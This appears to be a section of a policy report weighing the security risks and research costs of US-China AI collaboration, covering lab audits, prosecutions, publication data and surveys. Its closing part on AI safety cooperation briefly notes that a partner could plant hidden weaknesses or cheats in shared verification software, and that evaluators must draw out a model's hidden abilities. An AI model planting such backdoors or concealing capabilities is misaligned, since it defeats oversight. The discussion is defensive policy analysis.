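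The House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA* reports that each year US universities admit thousands of Chinese nationals with academic ties to China's military and defence industry. Such ties are a weak basis for suspecting any particular student, because so many Chinese universities have them.

### Two Chinese AI laboratories

The best-known audit specific to AI is *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, which the risk consultancy Strategy Risks published in December 2025. The Human Rights Foundation paid for the study and summarises it in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). The study covers Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). According to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), the two laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August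 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors.

The evidence that the laboratories have ties to China's security agencies and military is fairly strong. SAIRI's director since 2020 has been a senior scientist from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state company that built a policing platform used in the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. SAIRI also works with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and Zhejiang Lab has six partner institutes in the PLA. SAIRI's papers also acknowledge US public funding, citing the NSF 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once.

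Some of the research is plainly useful for surveillance. A 2024 paper by researchers at Zhejiang Lab and Carnegie Mellon University, funded by the NSF and the Navy, was about tracking many objects at once. The University of Bath listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner in a $13 million programme that included recognising people by how they walk.

Other examples are much weaker. AlphaTracker was built to track laboratory mice, and NTD describes it as a tool for analysing animal behaviour, but the foundation describes it as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". Someone could adapt the method to people, but police who want to track people already have software designed for that.

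The main conclusion also appears in two versions. The foundation's release says the collaborations "risk enabling" human rights abuses, while Fox News quotes Strategy Risks as saying they "facilitated" abuses and the transfer of sensitive US technology. The published examples support the first version. To support the second, Strategy Risks would need to trace a method from one of these papers into a system the police used. The study's argument is mostly about the partners. In a passage quoted by NTD, it says the risk comes from the laboratories' ties to the defence sector and "not from the scientific framing of the projects themselves".

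### What a military gains from a joint paper

An obvious objection to banning Chinese co-authors is that the papers would still be public. *China and the US have long collaborated in 'open research'* (Tang and Klepper, 2025) describes a long-standing practice of making findings open to everyone, and lawmakers' worry that China uses that openness to catch up militarily. A PLA engineer can download a tracking paper from Carnegie Mellon whether or not a Chinese laboratory helped write it, and can also run the code if it has been released.

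The partnership itself helped the military only if the Chinese partner learned something that the published paper didn't contain, or learned its findings early enough to matter. That knowledge must then have reached a military or police unit that could use it. Fox News reports the study's argument that Chinese law compels every organisation to share information with the security services. Such a law would make it easier for knowledge to reach those units, but it wouldn't affect whether the partner gained any from the collaboration.

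The best reply to the objection is that collaboration can pass on tacit knowledge. The visiting student in the earlier example would take home skills that the paper leaves out, and a Chinese group that holds weekly calls with a stronger American group might learn such skills too. But two people can appear on a 20-author paper without ever having spoken, and an audit counts that paper the same way as one produced through close collaboration. Both sides also learn, and the Americans may gain more when the Chinese group is stronger.

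Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, found that computer vision was the most active subfield in AI papers co-authored by people from those forces, and that the overwhelming majority of these papers were in Chinese. An audit of English-language papers with Western co-authors will therefore miss most of the AI research that the security forces publish, including any work built on methods they had only read about.

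The House Select Committee on the CCP has made stronger claims. Its report *Divided Loyalties* (2025) cites the committee's earlier conclusion that American researchers had enabled major Chinese advances in fields including AI. Co-authorship data can't establish that. A better test would follow the Chinese co-authors after the collaboration and check whether their military colleagues adopted a method sooner than similar groups that had only the published paper. That would be slow and difficult, and some of the necessary records are secret.

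### What prosecutors could prove

Courts demand better evidence than audits, and prosecutors can obtain emails, contracts and bank records. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, should therefore have been a good source of evidence on transfer, but the department never published a full list of cases or defined what counted as one. In December 2021, journalists at MIT Technology Review compiled their own database of 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, partly because many cases were still pending and some defendants, such as hackers in China, were out of reach of US authorities.

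Only about a quarter of the 77 cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. The prosecutions of professors were mostly about disclosure, and several went badly:

| Researcher | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber, chemist at Harvard | Lying about ties to Wuhan and failing to report income from there | A jury convicted Lieber in December 2021 |
| Anming Hu, engineer at Tennessee | Hiding a Chinese post from NASA | The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted Hu in September 2021 |
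| Gang Chen, engineer at MIT | Hiding Chinese ties from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 |
| Feng Tao, chemist at Kansas | Hiding a Chinese post from the university and funders | A jury convicted Tao on four counts in April 2022, and judges had overturned all four by July 2024 |

Even Lieber's conviction doesn't establish whether he transferred anything. The jury found that he had lied to investigators and on tax returns. Prosecutors didn't charge him with giving Wuhan anything that belonged to Harvard or the US government, and they didn't need to prove that he had in order to convict him.

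Two cases were more closely related to AI. Prosecutors accused a machine-learning student at Indiana University of hiding Chinese military service on a visa application. They also charged a visiting researcher at UCLA with destroying a hard drive while the FBI was investigating whether sensitive software or technical data had gone to China's National University of Defense Technology. The government dropped both cases in July 2021, so no court decided whether the software or data had been transferred.

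There appears to be no public case in which a court found that a university AI researcher had unlawfully passed technology to China. Courts have convicted people in related cases. In 2008, a decade before the China Initiative, a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of export offences unrelated to AI. Roth had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to controlled data from an Air Force drone project, and had taken some of it on a trip to China. In industry, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and software.

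Transfer can take place without producing convictions, because the practices involved may be legal. Hannas and Chang's central claim was that most of them are. University AI researchers also publish most of their work, which leaves little to steal. The court record does suggest that theft from university AI laboratories is not common, since prosecutors spent more than three years closely investigating academics with Chinese ties and mostly alleged paperwork offences, some of which they couldn't prove.

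### Song-Chun Zhu's move to Beijing

Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent computer-vision researcher, spent nearly two decades at UCLA. In 2020 Zhu moved to Beijing, took a chair at Peking University and set up the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Newsweek reported in November 2023 that Zhu had received at least $30 million in US federal grants, some of it from the Pentagon. Two House committees then asked UCLA and the funders why the money had continued while Zhu had ties to China. Those ties included a research institute near Wuhan and, according to the committees, membership of a talent programme.

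The public allegations are that Zhu had divided commitments and that funders vetted him carelessly. They don't include stealing code, leaking secrets or breaking export rules, and no prosecutor has publicly charged Zhu with a crime. The public record doesn't settle whether he told UCLA and the agencies everything their forms required.

Zhu's move to China probably transferred more AI knowledge than most of the joint papers in the audits did. A senior researcher brings years of judgement about which ideas work and can train students in person. American taxpayers helped pay for Zhu's experience, though they got two decades of published research and many UCLA graduates in return.

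None of the US rules on collaboration would have prevented the move. Better disclosure might have led funders to end the grants sooner, and under today's rules membership of a malign talent programme would have disqualified Zhu from federal funding. But losing American grants would have given Zhu another reason to leave. The only policy in this debate aimed directly at preventing such departures is Hannas and Chang's proposal to make it easier and more attractive for foreign-born AI researchers to stay.

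## What publication data, natural experiments and surveys show about the cost of restriction

The harm from restriction should be easier to measure than transfer, because joint papers, grants and careers leave public records. But it is difficult to separate changes caused by US policy from those that would have happened anyway.

### A falling share of a growing total

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, used Scopus, a large database of scientific papers, to follow China's output from 2018 onwards. China's international co-authorship share, the percentage of its papers with at least one author based abroad, fell in every field Wagner analysed. That sounds as if foreign scientists were pulling away from China. Wagner's totals, rounded here, point to something else:

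| China's papers | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 | +117% |
| Chinese authors only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 | +133% |
| With a foreign co-author | 140,000 | 230,000 | +64% |
| International co-authorship share | 23% | 18% | about −5.5 points |

Chinese scientists wrote about 90,000 more papers with foreigners in 2025 than in 2018. The share fell because purely domestic papers grew about twice as fast. (Wagner gives the growth in all papers as 54%, which is the increase divided by the 2025 total. Divided by the 2018 total, as is usual, it is 117%.)

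The share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, materials science, physics and chemical engineering, which security policy targets, but by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and the health professions. If the policy were driving the decline, the targeted fields should have lost the most. Wagner attributes the pattern to scientists putting up with extra trouble to keep their most valuable partners and letting the others go. Restrictions would then mostly end collaborations that posed little risk.

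The evidence doesn't establish this criticism of the policy, which would be serious if true. Percentage points are a poor way to compare fields that start from different levels. A field that drops from 60% to 45% loses 15 points and one that drops from 20% to 15% loses five, although each has lost a quarter of its share. Domestic research in the health fields also grew quickly, encouraged by Chinese policy, and this growth lowers the share even if no foreign partner leaves.

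Wagner acknowledges that the study has no causal design and that publication data miss partnerships that fear prevented. The field categories are also broad, since "computer science" includes work on both tumour scans and drone navigation. The abstract describes 27 fields up to 2025, but the main comparison of shares covers only 20 fields up to 2022.

Wagner also compared samples of 4,000 papers from 2014–2017 and 5,000 from 2019–2023 for signs that Chinese computer scientists had changed how they describe their work. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the titles and abstracts of papers with Chinese authors, while its use fell by 53% worldwide. Use of "jamming" fell by 51% in the Chinese papers but rose almost fivefold worldwide. Wagner interprets these changes as scientists avoiding sensitive words.

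The full word list makes it hard to believe that authors were avoiding certain words to look harmless. Use of "face recognition", which means the same as "facial recognition", fell by about 31% in the Chinese papers and 32% worldwide. Use of "drone" rose by 629% in the Chinese papers, against 147% worldwide. An author trying to look harmless would surely have avoided "drone" first. Wagner calls the sample preliminary, and some of these terms may be so rare that a few papers account for the change.

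### Fewer papers with Americans

Wagner's totals cover partners from every country, so they can hide a fall in work with one of them. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a Quincy Institute paper by Simon and Wagner (2025), reports that the number of papers with both US and Chinese authors fell 18%, from a peak of about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. Data from Clarivate, which runs a rival database, show a similar drop between 2017 and 2024.

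The two findings are compatible if Chinese scientists found partners elsewhere, and a rough subtraction suggests that they did. Assuming the US-China count stayed near 45,000 papers, China's international total excluding those papers rose from about 85,000 in the late 2010s to about 185,000 in 2025. The years don't line up exactly, so the figures show only the direction of change, but a small mismatch in dates wouldn't explain a doubling.

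The fall was specific to China. Between 2017 and 2024, US papers with the European Union grew by 21%, those with Japan stayed about level and those with India nearly doubled. US policy is one possible explanation, but China also kept its borders largely closed for most of three years during the pandemic, and its government was pushing for scientific self-reliance. If joint papers peaked in 2017, the China Initiative can't have started the decline, because it began in late 2018 and papers often appear years after the work begins.

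Simon and Wagner describe the decline as concentrated in sensitive technology. Over ten years, US-China papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54%, and those on advanced wireless communication fell by about the same. Papers on genetic associations rose by 78% and those on liver disease by 56%. These results can be consistent with Wagner's later finding that computer science held up well, because the first analysis counts papers with Americans on narrow topics, while the later one measures the share of papers with coauthors from any foreign country in broad fields. Chinese computer scientists could write half as many neural network papers with Americans and make up the difference by writing more with Britons and Singaporeans.

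The topic figures also need to be compared with worldwide trends. Topic modelling, a statistical method for finding themes in large collections of text, fell by 51%, but newer language models have replaced it for much of that work worldwide. Water treatment and urban transport each fell by about 46%, and neither is obviously sensitive for military reasons. Political pressure probably explains some of the decline in AI topics, but how much is unclear because researchers also change topics for scientific reasons.

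### What happened to scientists with Chinese partners

Natural experiments give better evidence because they compare people affected by a policy with similar people who were not, before and after the policy began. Both groups lived through the pandemic and the same changes in scientific fashion, so the comparison removes much of what makes raw counts hard to interpret.

In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating grant holders over undisclosed foreign ties, mostly with China. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with partners in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive than the second, and the gap was wider when the researchers accounted for the papers' impact. The relative decline was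 greatest in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on collaboration with China. This pattern is consistent with the investigations being the cause, although the evidence is about biomedicine, not AI.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design across science and engineering. The affected group had written at least three papers with Chinese scientists between 2009 and 2013. The comparison group had collaborated abroad, but never with China. Everyone in both groups had kept publishing and had held at least one grant. After matching on earlier characteristics, 6,926 scientists remained in the affected group and 13,685 in the comparison group, with no significant differences between the groups before the tensions.

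The groups diverged from 2019. Scientists with Chinese partners received about 17.5% less federal money a year than they would have if they had kept pace with the comparison group (a regression estimate of −0.193 on a logarithmic scale). Their funding from all sources was 10.8% lower, though this estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, against 5% of the comparison group. Some of those who stopped may have continued doing research in companies, as is common in computing.

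Scientists with Chinese partners also changed topics more. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in each scientist's new papers with those cited in their earlier ones. Scientists who moved furthest from their old work had no significant loss of federal funding relative to similar scientists in the comparison group, while those who stayed closer to it lost more. Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose charges were dropped, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

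Changing topics gave no detectable protection to scientists of Asian descent, whom the team identified by running names through software, or to early-career scientists. In high-risk fields, such as nanotechnology and electronic sensors, scientists who changed topics lost even more funding. The label "high-risk" needs care because Li and colleagues applied it to fields where more scientists had stopped publishing, not to fields named in a policy. Scientists also choose whether to change topics. Those who are energetic and have good contacts may find it easier both to switch and to win grants, so switching itself may explain less of the benefit.

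Grant records list awards but not rejected applications, so it is unclear whether agencies turned these scientists down or the scientists stopped applying. Clearer review standards would help if reviewers were unfairly suspicious of anyone with a Chinese co-author, but if scientists were too frightened to apply, the standards might do little until scientists trusted them.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that after the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had earlier worked with Americans saw declines in the average quality of their papers and of their co-authors. They also worked less with Americans and moved towards more basic research. The most productive researchers and those in fields led by the United States were affected most.

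Supporters of restriction could count this as a success, since losing American partners hurt Chinese scientists. The finding also counts against Simon and Wagner's view that decoupling has not slowed China, which rests on national totals that kept rising but might have risen faster without it. But the affected researchers were scientists in general, and Aghion and colleagues did not measure whether their work mattered to the military. Making a Chinese chemist's papers slightly worse does nothing for US security unless the chemistry had military value.

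### Fear and paperwork

A survey by Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) helps explain the funding gap that Li and colleagues found. It covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. A group that large could account for a good part of the gap, even if agencies treated every application fairly.

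These percentages probably overstate how common the fear was. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which had campaigned against the China Initiative, helped run the survey, and scientists who were worried had more reason to answer it. Most responded while the Initiative was running or had just ended. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving. But a survey of more than a thousand academics doesn't need to be representative to show that many of them were afraid.

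In Britain, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) covered a University of Manchester report in which academics criticised tighter security measures. Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes the method. The team used publication records to find UK academics with foreign partners, surveyed them and then interviewed some at length. These academics are the right people to ask about obstacles to collaboration, but they also have the most reason to dislike the rules, and they can't say much about the risks the rules prevent.

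Some of the complaints are about vagueness rather than strictness. RAND Europe surveyed more than 80 UK academics for the Foreign Office, and many were "confused and frustrated" by a China policy of deliberate ambiguity, according to Research Professional News' *Call for clearer guidance*. Scientists who don't know what is prohibited will also avoid work that is allowed. NSF's proposed ban could have the same effect because it doesn't define "collaboration".

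Compliance also takes time. Times Higher Education's *Academics’ time increasingly taken up with research security* (2024) reports a survey by Digital Science, a company that sells research software, of 380 academics and university staff in 70 countries. About 45% said they spent more time on research security than five years earlier, and 58% expected to spend more in another five years. The survey gives no hours, so the size of the burden is unclear.

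### Joint research in AI

The US and Chinese AI communities were working together less than their size would predict long before the present rules. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. Raw counts can mislead, because two countries that publish a great deal will write many papers together even if they have no special interest in each other. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia. But those 52 were about 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were 5% of Italy's, so the tie with France mattered far more to Tunisia than to Italy.

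To correct for this, Gallo and colleagues generated random networks for each year. Each country kept, on average, its real numbers of partner countries and joint papers, but its partners were chosen at random. They then checked whether each pair of countries had written more papers together than in the random networks. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had no such tie with each other. The number of joint US-China AI papers had grown since 2000, but it fell increasingly far below what the random networks predicted. Researchers in the two countries also cited each other less than expected.

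Because this gap opened in the 2000s, the China Initiative and the later disclosure rules can't be its main cause. Language, distance and China's growing supply of domestic partners are plausible explanations. The study covers papers only through 2021, so it can't show whether US policy has widened the gap since then.

Among third countries, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Canada and Japan grew closer to both. India, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. Britain still works with China a great deal, as the Times Higher Education headline *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China* indicates. A quarter can still be less than expected given how much China publishes, but it means a US-style ban would harm British AI research more than Gallo and colleagues' map of alliances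 might suggest.

Evidence on how good the lost papers might have been comes from Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues (2024), who studied more than five million AI papers and 350,000 AI scientists. They matched papers written jointly by US and Chinese scientists with similar papers by scientists from only one of the two countries, and found that the joint papers had more impact throughout the period studied.

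Selection could explain much of the difference. Working across a twelve-hour time difference is tiresome, so people are more likely to do it for a promising idea or an excellent partner. Matching can adjust for what a database records, such as the authors' earlier success, but not for how good the idea was. A joint paper also has colleagues in two countries who may notice and cite it. The same problems affect Wagner's figures, in which China's international papers received 1.7 to 1.9 times the world average number of citations for their field and year, while its domestic papers only recently reached the average.

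Aghion and colleagues' result is more persuasive on this point because they followed the same researchers before and after a disruption. Chinese scientists' papers got worse after they lost American co-authors, which should not have happened if partners contributed nothing and good scientists merely found each other. So collaboration probably improves research, though by less than a simple comparison of citations implies. There is no equally good estimate for AI alone, or for how much American AI researchers lose when a Chinese partner leaves.

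### Which researchers come and stay

The United States has kept most of its leading Chinese AI researchers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, traced 100 top Chinese AI researchers working at US universities and companies in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Song-Chun Zhu's return to Beijing was therefore unusual, at least among well-established researchers.

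This figure is reassuring given the fear that Xie and colleagues recorded, because most of these researchers stayed despite any wish they had to leave. But they had jobs, and often families and green cards, which gave them reasons to stay. The figure doesn't cover students who would have come in 2022 but went to Singapore or stayed at Tsinghua instead. Simon and Wagner report that since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have gone there. A country can keep nearly all its senior researchers while attracting fewer of their potential replacements.

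A rule President Trump issued in May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from the US if they have ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research is meant to serve the armed forces as well. In 2021 CSET researchers estimated that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year from US graduate programmes. They had to estimate because the government had not published a list of the universities concerned. The figure covers all of science and engineering, so the number who would have worked on AI is smaller and unknown.

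The order is meant to stop students from taking tacit knowledge home, which a ban on joint papers does little to prevent. But the order also keeps out students who would have stayed for good, and consular officers have little way of telling which applicants those are. If students who come to the United States for AI doctorates resemble the researchers Carnegie traced, most of those the order turns away would have ended up working for American employers.

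### AI safety research with a rival

Collaboration on AI safety can benefit both countries, whichever gains more from a paper, because an accident with a powerful AI system in one could harm the other. Chinese researchers are already important partners in this field. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

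A Cold War precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had such locks, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons themselves.

AI safety research is sometimes hard to separate from the technology it is meant to make safe. Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of joint work. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They then examine how these dangers apply to four areas of research.

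They think two of the areas are relatively suitable for collaboration. The first is verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Confirming a figure like that doesn't make the system more capable. A partner might build a secret way to cheat into the verification tools, so they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. The second is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, where the partners mostly write down what both already know.

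It is harder to cooperate safely on infrastructure and methods for evaluating models. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. To find a model's hidden abilities, evaluators need techniques that draw out its best performance, and these can also make the model more useful for other purposes. Testing whether a model can attack a power grid may require details of the grid. Bucknall and colleagues still see safer projects in these areas, such as joint tests of whether models produce false or biased content.

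Bucknall and colleagues based these judgements on reasoning, not measurement, and did not try to estimate the benefits. But the judgements show that a project's subject can matter as much as the partner. NSF's list ban, which depends only on the partner, would stop an American professor from using an NSF grant to work with Beihang on checking compliance with an AI treaty.
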